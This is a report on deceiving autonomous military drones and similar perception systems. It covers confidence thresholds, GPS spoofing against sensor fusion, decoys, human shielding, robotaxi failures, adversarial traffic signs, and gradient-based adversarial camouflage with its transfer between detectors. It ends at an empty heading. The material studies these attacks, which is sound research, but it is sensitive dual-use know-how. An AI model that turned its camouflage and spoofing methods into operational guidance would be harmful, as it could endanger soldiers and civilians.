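# Deceiving Autonomous Military Systems: Decoys, False Navigation Signals and Civilian Shielding

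## How autonomous weapons and drones perceive, and where deception enters

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Few weapons in service fully meet that definition. Drones and missiles that leave part of the work to software are much more common. The software may recognise a vehicle in video, follow it as it moves, or hold a course after the satellite signal is lost. All of these systems act on what their sensors receive, which an opponent can change. Armies used dummy guns and painted nets to deceive human observers long before such software existed, but now a program may be the only observer, at least for the last seconds before a strike. In this report, the deployer is the side that uses such a system, and the adversary is the side that tries to deceive it.

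### One strike, from camera to impact

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a small $50 to $100 module, with a camera and a computer board, that fits on the front of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, the cheap kind that a pilot steers by live video. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a demonstration in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a moving truck in the zoomed part of the picture and flips one switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the onboard computer takes over and steers the drone into the truck. One algorithm tracks the truck, another manages the flight, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline while it moves.

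In a more autonomous system, a camera delivers thirty or more frames a second, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A detector, a model that marks objects in sensor data, returns a list for each frame. Each entry has a box, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one path and predicts where the next box should appear. Once a person or a software rule decides to engage, the flight controller steers towards the box until impact. CSIS calls the early steps automatic target recognition and divides them into detecting, classifying and tracking. Machine perception is the broader term for all the steps by which software turns sensor data into estimates of what is present and where.

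With The Fourth Law's module, the pilot detects and classifies the target by eye, and software then tracks it. ZIR, a kit from another Ukrainian firm, uses a model that marks targets by itself, including infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks and civilian cars, and can lock on to them from 1 km away.

Each stage works on the output of the stage before it, so a flight controller given a bounding box steers towards it regardless of what the box contains.

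### The confidence threshold

A detector usually gives each possible target a confidence score rather than a definite answer. It might score a tank at 0.94, the tractor behind it at 0.61 and a shadow at 0.22. The deployer sets a threshold, and the software discards any detection that scores below it. The system can still report a target where there is none (a false positive) or miss one that is there (a false negative). As long as the scores of tanks and other objects overlap, no threshold can eliminate both errors.

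An invented example shows the trade-off in setting a detector's threshold. A drone films an area with 1,000 objects that might pass for a tank at a glance, and ten of them are tanks. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds nine of the ten tanks but also reports 2 percent of the other 990 objects, or about 20. Of its 29 reports, 9 are right, fewer than one in three. At a threshold of 0.9, suppose it finds six tanks and reports 0.2 percent of the other objects, or about 2. Six of its eight reports are then right, but it misses four tanks instead of one.

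The same arithmetic makes a low error rate hard to interpret. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that detects drones and missiles by sound, but does not specify what the percentage measures. If it is the share of alarms that are false, operators can trust nearly every alarm. If it is the share of harmless sounds that set off an alarm, and the microphones pick up a thousand cars and birds for every drone, there will be 16 false alarms for every drone.

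People set the threshold before the flight, based on the consequences of each kind of error. A low threshold makes sense if a false positive only wastes a drone, but not if it might lead to a strike on a family car. Either choice gives the adversary some advantage. If the threshold is high, say 0.9, camouflage can hide a tank just by lowering its score from 0.94 to 0.89. If it is low, even a crude dummy will pass as a target.

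Checking several frames prevents fewer false detections than one might hope. Suppose a bush has a one-in-ten chance of being mistaken for a tank in any single frame. If the errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of five in a row would be one in 100,000, and a tracker that required five detections would almost never lock on to a bush. But successive frames of the same bush look much alike, so errors tend to repeat, and a good dummy tank looks like a tank in every frame. The detector's score is also unreliable when an object is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, because the detector still gives it a score, which can be high.

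### How a drone estimates its own position

A drone has to reach the right place before it can find a truck, and it uses a second chain of data to get there. Satellite navigation systems such as GPS calculate a position from timed satellite signals. The error is typically a few metres and does not grow during the flight, but the signals are faint when they reach the receiver, and an adversary can jam or imitate them.

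Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. It starts from a known point and adds up measured acceleration and rotation, so every measurement error stays in the sum. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten, because the position error grows with the square of the elapsed time.

A camera can help in two ways. Visual odometry uses the shift of the ground between frames to estimate how far the drone has moved. Like inertial navigation, it drifts, and it also needs enough visible detail on the ground. The American drone maker Skydio told CSIS that its version at first worked only below 30 m, because there were too few visual features higher up, and that its engineers later extended it to 300 m. Scene matching compares the camera picture with stored images of the terrain to give an absolute position. Molfar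 Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles already carried a system of this kind in the 1980s. According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints and compare camera images with satellite and terrain data in the onboard computer.

Sensor fusion combines these readings into one estimate. In the simplest case, the software weights each reading by one over the square of its expected error. Suppose the satellite reading has an expected error of 3 m, and the estimate from the inertial sensors and camera has one of 30 m. The weights are 1/9 and 1/900, a ratio of 100 to 1, so the combined position lies 99 percent of the way towards the satellite reading. This works well when the signal is genuine. But if a counterfeit signal puts the drone 20 m too far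 east, the combined position also moves almost 20 m east, and the 20 m disagreement is hard to detect because the inertial and camera estimate could itself be off by 30 m.

Fielded systems are more elaborate. Software from the US firm Shield AI uses factor graph optimisation, which estimates the path that best fits many camera, GPS and inertial readings at once. It still has to weight each sensor's readings.

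The two chains meet over the search area. If the position estimate is wrong, a detector that works perfectly will search the wrong village.

### Which decisions people still take

CSIS reports that the distance at which onboard software recognises a target has grown from 300 m to about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. The report dates from March 2025 and covers events only through 2024, so newer equipment may well do better. A longer recognition distance helps drones get past jamming, which drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. The portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment reach some 200 to 300 m. A drone that can only lock on at 300 m does so at the edge of the jammed zone, while one that locks on at 1 km no longer needs its pilot by the time the jamming starts.

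CSIS reports that drones that fly the final approach by themselves succeed in 70 to 80 percent of strikes, against 10 to 20 percent without such software. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which is some reassurance, although the companies have an interest in the answer and CSIS cites no trial. CSIS's summary that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed fits a starting point of 20 percent. From 10 percent, the gain would be seven- or eightfold. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, according to CSIS, so the gain over them is only 1.4- to 2.7-fold. These figures don't measure how often the drones hit dummies.

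The operator usually selects an object and leaves the final approach to software. With VGI-9, which drone manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, the pilot confirms the target by eye and activates the lock. The drone then dives without needing further input, though the pilot can still adjust its course slightly while the radio link lasts. Before the software takes over, people have already chosen where to fly, which object to hit and whether to hit it.

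This division of labour also has an economic reason. Cheap strike drones usually have cameras too crude and flight times too short to search for targets, as Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* explains, so dedicated scout drones do the searching. In August 2026, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, still described machine vision at scale as taking over only after an operator has chosen the target.

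In one reported case, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. An operator had programmed it to fly to the station, where its software was supposed to pick the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building.

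The evidence for its autonomy comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. According to Meduza, they found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator, and no radio transmissions from a group of about six drones. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone held unencrypted terrain images and code that showed which kinds of target to attack. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the Times article. The evidence that this type of drone is autonomous is therefore stronger than the evidence about this particular one.

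The other report concerns a Ukrainian test. In June 2026 New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) quoted a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who said that a test two years earlier had used drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays that the test involved ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and that two Russian soldiers died. The source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the drone maker Aero Center, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Piloted drones later found the bodies, and the autonomous drones were inferred to have killed them. The claim therefore rests on one manufacturer's word and on an inference, at a front line where soldiers die of many causes. A Ukrainian commander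 in the same account said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people take the key decisions. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has nonetheless said that the country is testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently.

| System | Who chooses the area | Who chooses the object | Who steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
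| Lock-on module such as VGI-9 | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia, as reported | Operator | Software, from trained types of object | Software |
| Aero Center's test, as reported | Deployer | Software, anything in the area | Software |

Whether a dummy has to deceive a person or a machine depends on the entry in the third column. It has to deceive the pilot when the drone uses a lock-on module, but it has to deceive only the detector when the target is chosen by the Zaporizhzhia drones.

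### Deception and its neighbours

An adversary deceives an autonomous system through its sensors by changing the scene, or the signals that reach the sensors, so that the system draws a wrong conclusion while working as designed. Hacking is different because the attacker gets into the computer or the radio link and alters code or commands. In data poisoning, someone slips corrupted examples into the training data, so the model is defective before the drone flies. Shooting the drone down or burning out its camera isn't deception, because it stops the drone from observing rather than misleading it.

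Jamming is a borderline case of deception because it also acts on a receiver from outside, but it only removes information. Spoofing, or sending a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as real, is deception in the full sense because it replaces real information with false information.

These categories overlap. Investigators used the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia to learn what the drone would attack. Reading a captured computer is not itself deception, but it reveals what to disguise and what to imitate. Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to stop the other side from copying it, and this risk gives them a second reason to do so. A dummy meant to deceive one flight can also poison the training data. Developers update their models with recent footage from the front, and if an annotator mistakes a dummy in that footage for a tank, the next model will learn to classify the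 dummy as a tank.

As drones do more on board, deception becomes more important relative to other countermeasures. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN note that visual navigation makes a weapon less dependent on satellites and so less exposed to jamming and spoofing. A drone without an antenna has no radio link to cut or take over in flight, but it does have a camera, which a decoy might fool. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (October 2026) covers both why electronic warfare may be losing its effect on AI-guided drones and what dummy targets can do against them.

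### Hide, fake, displace, exploit restraint

An adversary who works through the sensors may have any of four aims, and each attacks a different point in the chain.

Nets, smoke and the stripes that some crews have painted on their trucks are meant to hide an object by causing a false negative, either by keeping its score below the threshold or by getting it labeled as something harmless.

Faking a target means causing a false positive. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS gives mixed assessments of how well this works against software. In its summary, it credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but it also lists telling real threats from elaborate deceptions among the most pressing obstacles. Both can be true if the software does better than a tired soldier and still errs often, but CSIS gives no error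 rate for either.

Displacement deceives a system about location while leaving its label for the object correct. The adversary moves a tracker's bounding box off the truck and on to something else, or shifts the drone's estimate of its own position away from its true location. A test that only counts how many tanks a detector finds will not reveal this weakness, because the detector may have made no mistake.

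Exploiting restraint differs from the other forms of deception because it can work even when perception is entirely correct. The camera shows a tank with civilians beside it, the software labels both, and the adversary counts on a decision not to fire. Human shielding, the use of civilians or other protected persons to deter an attack on a military target, works this way and need not involve any falsehood. It depends on some source of restraint, either a rule in the software or a person who must confirm the target. If Kokhanovskyi's account is right, the quadcopters near Bakhmut had neither once they reached their area, so the presence of civilians would not have stopped them. A model like ZIR's, which has a separate label for civilian cars, makes it possible to write a rule that spares them. The adversary can then exploit that rule, and the shield works better the more faithfully the deployer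 follows it.

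## Accident and attack: how deception in war differs from failures in civilian driving

Self-driving cars also depend on cameras, detectors and trackers, and their failures are far better documented in public than those of military drones. American companies that run such cars must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. A deployer could learn much from these reports, but they describe almost no deliberate attempts to make the cars fail. How much this matters depends on which of two kinds of error one measures.

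### Average-case and worst-case error

Let $f$ be a detector, $x$ an input such as a camera frame, and $y$ the correct answer. A loss function $\ell$ scores each answer. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a vehicle that the detector misses and 0 for one that it finds. Average-case error is the expected loss over ordinary conditions:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

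Here $D$ is the distribution of scenes that the detector normally meets, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenes drawn from it. With the simple loss, this is just the share of vehicles that the detector misses. Worst-case error keeps the average over scenes but lets an opponent alter each scene first:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

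The set $B(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the opponent may use, and the maximum corresponds to the most damaging one. *WAT* (2023), a paper on training models against worst-case inputs, gives both formulas and lets the opponent use any input within a fixed distance of the original. For a photograph, that might mean no pixel changes by more than a barely visible amount. The opponent can also leave the scene alone, so worst-case error is never lower than average-case error. It can be far higher. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a model with a low average error may still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input.

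Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 vehicles in testing, an error rate of 1 percent. The adversary learns that all ten had a dusty tarpaulin over the bonnet, and puts one on all 1,000. If the tarpaulin caused the misses, the detector now misses every vehicle, even though nobody has altered it and the test result was correct.

The adversary still needs the right common feature. If 40 vehicles in the test had tarpaulins and the detector found 30 of them, a tarpaulin hides a vehicle only a quarter of the time, and the adversary gets about 250 misses. Even if only ten vehicles had tarpaulins and the detector missed them all, the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An adversary who has never seen the test results has a harder task, because they must infer the feature from which vehicles survive.

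The set of allowed changes is harder to define in war than in a research paper. Researchers usually keep the changes small, so that the correct answer stays the same and they can search the set by computer. An adversary can repaint a truck, park it in a barn or fill the valley with smoke. Only money, time and imagination limit the adversary, and the deployer has to guess at all three. Any worst-case figure for a weapon therefore depends on these guesses.

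### Failures that nobody arranged

In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for school buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was holding up the bus, and moved the car on to clear the way. It had registered the bus correctly but applied the wrong priority. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

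The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In November, NHTSA began to review whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

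Waymo's trouble with freeway construction followed a similar course. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the failures to software that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, so it is unclear how much of the fault lay in perception. All the cars had new software by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving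 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A robotaxi from Zoox, another American company, had a plainer failure of perception. On 20 June 2026, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. The empty car drove in, braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. Zoox said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in some situations. The company found no similar events and updated its 105 cars by 15 July.

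Nobody caused these failures on purpose. The road crews wanted drivers to see the cones, and nobody started the fire to blind a camera. Each flaw appeared only when ordinary traffic happened to produce the right circumstances, which for the school buses led to 12 citations in about seven weeks. An opponent who understood the flaw could have produced those circumstances at will.

### The road and the front

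A robotaxi company chooses much of what its cars will face. On 20 April 2026 a Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The first remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was to keep the cars away from places and weather with a raised risk of flooding. Waymo applied it the same day, before anyone had solved the software problem. A military that deploys autonomous drones also has some choice, since it picks the hour and place of an attack, but it cannot exclude the smoke, nets and dummies that the adversary has put there. If the drones do badly in woodland, the adversary can move into the woods.

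Training data are also harder to collect for military systems than for civilian cars. A company that needs more pictures of pedestrians can send out more cars. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Armed forces cannot collect pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles that way. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that they may have many images of one type, such as overhead views, and very few of any other. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. Ukraine's developers are better placed because drones film the front every day, but the adversary can influence how its vehicles look in that footage.

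Civilian roads are also set up to help the driver, whereas an army does not tell its opponent where its guns are. A school bus has flashing lights and a stop arm so that drivers notice it. Under new rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, emergency officials can also send robotaxi companies a temporary "do not enter" zone, which the cars must leave or stay out of.

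If a robotaxi's software cannot make sense of the scene, the car can usually stop. The NTSB notes that engineers expect Level 4 automation, the level Waymo assigns to its system, to manage failures and stop safely without a driver. Stopping can also be dangerous. CNN's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that stalled robotaxis sometimes blocked first responders in the city that year, and that its fire department had logged more than 60 incidents with such cars since May 2022. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in flight, and a quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs out. The nearest equivalent is to call off the strike, which spares bystanders but also leaves the target intact, as an adversary who shelters among civilians intends.

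After an error, a robotaxi company can find out what happened. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first school-bus event on 22 September 2025, engineers traced the cause in October, and the last car had the fix on 17 November, 56 days after that first event. The cars kept their recordings, and the bus in Austin had its own cameras. A strike drone destroys its memory when it explodes, and its video link may have failed seconds earlier. If it hit a dummy, the adversary wants the deployer to keep believing the target was real. Meanwhile, the adversary gets good feedback because it can inspect the site the next morning and see which dummies drew fire. Waymo's repeated recalls show that good feedback doesn't guarantee a good fix, but Waymo did not face an opponent who changed the buses' appearance in response to its update.

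These differences determine what can be learned from miles driven or trials run. The Assembly committee puts Waymo's driving since 2023 at 61.5 million miles. If a type of failure happens at random once per million miles, that distance will contain about 60 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a quarter. If a type of failure never occurred in those miles, its rate is very probably below one per 20 million miles. Rivers relays Waymo's statement that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That statement rests on averages of this kind, and eleven wrong turns into closed lanes do not refute it. But the calculation assumes that future roads and software will resemble those already tested. The feature behind the school-bus failures was in the cars before August 2025 without causing them, so no number of earlier miles would have revealed how the August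 release would affect it.

Trial flights have the same limitation, but it is much more severe. If a drone finds its target in all of 300 trials, its failure rate is below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, provided the trials are a fair sample of the conditions it will meet. If the adversary then introduces something the trials left out, another 30,000 flights under the old conditions would not show how the drone handles it. Ukrainian interviewees told CSIS that drones that fly the final approach themselves succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time, but that figure is also an average across the defences Russian units were using at the time.

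### Attackers on civilian roads

Some people deliberately disable civilian driverless cars. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel published a video showing how to stop a robotaxi in San Francisco by putting a traffic cone on its hood. The car stays where it is until someone removes the cone. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the targets were Waymo and its then rival Cruise. One organiser told NPR that the group had enjoyed the image of billions of dollars of investment "being disabled by a common traffic cone". Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) counts dozens of such incidents over a few months.

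This is a worst-case failure, as defined above, on a public street. Cones almost never land on hoods by accident, so a test over ordinary traffic would give the problem almost no weight. But people who knew about it could cause it at will in any car that ran the same software. The tactic also exploited a sensible precaution, the car's refusal to drive with an object on its hood. The protest remained a nuisance largely because a stopped taxi is usually safe and because someone had to walk up and place each cone. The activists wanted to draw attention to their complaint that the city was a testing ground, not to hurt the passengers.

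Attacks on traffic signs involve more engineering. An attacker sticks a printed pattern on a sign so that the car's camera software no longer detects it, or puts up a poster that the software mistakes for a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. Most later work attacked academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the published sign-hiding methods on four commercially available car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

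The researchers reproduced three attack methods and prepared each with two publicly available detectors, because they had no access to the cars' own software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, giving five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations in all. The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car model, the attack succeeded all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers when attacks prepared on one academic model were tested on another.

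Published success rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 percent, failed against every car, while one of the two that succeeded had a published rate of only 18.9 percent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four models kept a detected sign in memory even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute, and dropped it only when the car had driven past the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment of the approach. If there are ten independent moments and the pattern works with a probability of 0.9 at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35 percent of the time ($0.9^{10}$). An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success, so even a pattern that works with a probability of 0.1 at each moment succeeds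 65 percent of the time. In war, a tracker with a long memory would likewise make camouflage harder and decoys easier.

But memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, because every attack failed on the one car without memory, and the only car on which any attack succeeded had it.

The 6.67 percent success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can test patterns in advance. It is an average over 30 combinations, so it describes an attacker who picks a pattern blindly. An attacker who could rent the vulnerable model and try all six patterns on it would find the two that worked, and could use either to succeed against its stop-sign display every time in these conditions. This attacker could defeat one of the five pairings of car and sign, while the other four resisted all six patterns. Three slow runs per combination in good light are too few to give exact rates.

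Recognition errors do not always cause driving errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its object more than 70 percent of the time but had no effect on the complete system, which included tracking, planning and control. In the simulated drives of *AD²* (2026), however, attacks that disturbed only some of the camera frames significantly degraded the driving. That paper notes that such whole-system tests remain rare in research on attacks. Without these tests, results from single detectors do not carry over to cars, and there is little reason to expect them to carry over to drones.

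### Military failures without an enemy's help

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental Air Force program for recognising targets. Defense One quotes him as saying that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time. The developers had first given it data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the result does not show which change reduced the program's accuracy.

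Military Times writes that the program scored roughly 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with data from a second sensor and no use in the field. The 25 percent is also a spoken estimate, given without a count of images. The mismatch between the program's accuracy and its confidence is still serious. If most of the wrong answers had confidence scores near 0.9, no sensible threshold would have removed them.

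No adversary took part. Simpson blamed the training data, and this was the ordinary problem of a system meeting inputs unlike those it was trained on. The Patriot air-defence system produced a deadlier example in the 2003 Iraq war, when it classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The American crew fired and killed both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists the causes that a British inquiry identified, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity. Armies build a cooperative environment for their own side, but one of its signals was missing here, much as the cones were missing at the fire that Zoox's car drove into.

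### A mixture of accident and attack

War and civilian driving both contain accidents and attacks, in very different proportions. Let $p$ be the share of encounters that an adversary has managed to shape in the most damaging way. The error that the deployer actually experiences is then roughly

$$(1-p)\,R_{\text{avg}} + p\,R_{\text{worst}}$$

For the detector in the earlier example, with an average error of 1 percent and a worst case of 100 percent, an adversary who treats just 100 of the 1,000 vehicles raises the share of misses from 1 to 10.9 percent. For San Francisco's robotaxis, $p$ was tiny even at the height of the cone protest, so average-case figures described their performance well. For a drone over a defended position, $p$ may be large, and it is likely to grow if the drone does well, because the enemy then has more reason to deceive it. Early results therefore tend to overstate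 how well a new system will perform once the enemy responds to it.

Accidents and attacks differ less in the flaws behind them, because an accident can show an adversary which flaw to exploit. The owner of a missile battery cannot choose the angle from which a sensor views it, but can choose how many missiles to park together, and Simpson's account suggests that this might matter. NHTSA publishes the circumstances of every recall, so other robotaxi companies can check their own software for the same fault. An army that published its failures in such detail, however, would save the adversary the work of finding them, so armies have good reason to keep them secret, even from allies who use the same detector.

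## Hiding from detectors: camouflage and adversarial patterns

Detection software misses a truck if the confidence score it assigns to the truck stays below the threshold for as long as the drone has the truck in view. Much of what hides a truck from people also hides it from software, because software cannot detect what the camera does not record. Detectors also fail in ways that people don't, and an adversary can exploit those failures even when the truck is plainly visible to people.

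### Three ways to lower the score

Nets, smoke and barns reduce the contrast or number of pixels a camera receives from a truck, so detectors of every design have less information. But a truck can't deliver supplies while it is in a barn, and smoke blows away.

The adversary can also make the truck look unlike the training data. A detector learns from labelled pictures which colours, textures and shapes go with the label "truck". If those features change enough, the truck is out of distribution and its score may fall. The adversary needs only a rough idea of the training pictures, but the result is hard to predict because a detector can also give an unfamiliar object a high score.

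The most elaborate method is to have a computer optimise a pattern against a particular model. Such patterns are a type of adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US think tank RAND, cite the famous example of a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern that caused a vision program to label it a rifle. Adversarial camouflage is a physical pattern or covering designed to make a detector miss or mislabel an object. The term can include stripes painted for that purpose, but researchers usually use it to mean an optimised pattern.

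### How the search works

The search runs in a simulator. Software wraps a candidate pattern $T$ around a 3D model of the vehicle, renders it under some viewing condition $v$ (an angle, a distance and a kind of light) and passes the picture to the detector. Let $R(T,v)$ be the picture and $s$ the detector's score for the vehicle. The adversary wants the pattern with the lowest average score over the range of views $V$:

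$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\big[s(R(T,v))\big]$$

A detector computes its score through arithmetic, so software can calculate how the score would change if any small area of the vehicle's surface became slightly darker or redder. Together, these sensitivities form the gradient. The program adjusts the color of every area slightly in the direction that lowers the score, renders the vehicle from another viewpoint and repeats the process many times.

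The previous section's definition of worst-case error let the opponent alter every scene separately. Nobody can repaint a truck between two video frames, so a single pattern has to work from every view, and it will usually cause less error than that theoretical maximum. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 80 places in a driving simulator under four kinds of light. They set the camera at 1,728 positions around the car, combining eight distances from 5 to 40 m, six elevation angles and 36 directions. Earlier patterns worked well from the front, the rear and above, but much worse from the side, where more of the surface they leave uncovered is visible.

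Variation in distance matters just as much. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents camouflage clothing designed to defeat software that looks for people in drone footage. The pattern hid the person in 93 percent of digital tests when the search for it included figures of several sizes, and in 59 percent when it did not.

A pattern must also work after it is printed and photographed. Fine speckle can deceive a detector in a digital file, but it blurs at a distance, so researchers penalise abrupt changes of colour or restrict the pattern in other ways. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, measured how much such restrictions weaken a pattern. They rendered cars as seen from above and calculated the share of previously detected cars that a pattern hid, minus any that it newly revealed.

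| Pattern on the car | Success in realistic renders |
|---|---|
| Optimised, without restrictions | 70% |
| Optimised, in blocks of about 15 cm | 64% |
| Optimised, in 15 cm blocks of five set colours, windows left clear | 45% |
| Random, in 15 cm blocks of five set colours | 20% |

The random pattern hid less than half as many cars as the most restricted optimised pattern, even though it also covered the windows. Its 20 percent is a rough measure of the effect of unfamiliarity alone. However, these detectors were easy to fool. They were trained on synthetic images, and on real images they scored well below detectors trained on real ones.

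### Why a pattern can work on an unfamiliar model

An adversary with a copy of the deployer's model can calculate its gradient directly, in what researchers call a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the adversary searches for a pattern using a substitute model and hopes that it also works against the deployer's model.

There is a simple reason why it might. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the substitute's score and $g_b$ that of the deployer's model, both for the same pattern. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the substitute's score changes the other model's score by about

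$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, this number is negative, and the step lowers both scores. Developers train most detectors for similar tasks on similar pictures, so the models rely on many of the same features and their gradients often point in similar directions. If the gradients are at right angles, the step doesn't change the score from the deployer's model, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the truck easier to detect.

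A long search on one substitute model also fits the pattern to that model's quirks, which other models may not share. Liu and colleagues found that patterns optimised on a single model lost much of their effect on models with very different designs. They therefore optimise against several models at once, chosen by the angles between their gradients. Models whose gradients are too similar add little, while models whose gradients differ strongly pull the pattern in contradictory directions.

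It is hard to predict how well a pattern optimised on one detector will work against another. The clothing pattern that Yan and colleagues optimised on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, succeeded 93 percent of the time against that model and 96 percent against the closely related Mask R-CNN, but only 40 percent against the less similar YOLOv3. A pattern optimised on YOLOv8 succeeded only 14 percent of the time against YOLOv9, although both models belong to the YOLO series.

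Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attack on an image classifier depends on the attacker's knowledge of it. They trained a small classifier that was right 73 percent of the time. An attacker who knew everything about it cut its accuracy to 8 percent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18 percent. Secrecy therefore prevented only 10 percentage points of a 65-point loss in accuracy. The result is weaker evidence about camouflage than about secrecy, because the attacker could alter every pixel of a small picture, which nobody can do to a truck on a road.

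### Striped trucks

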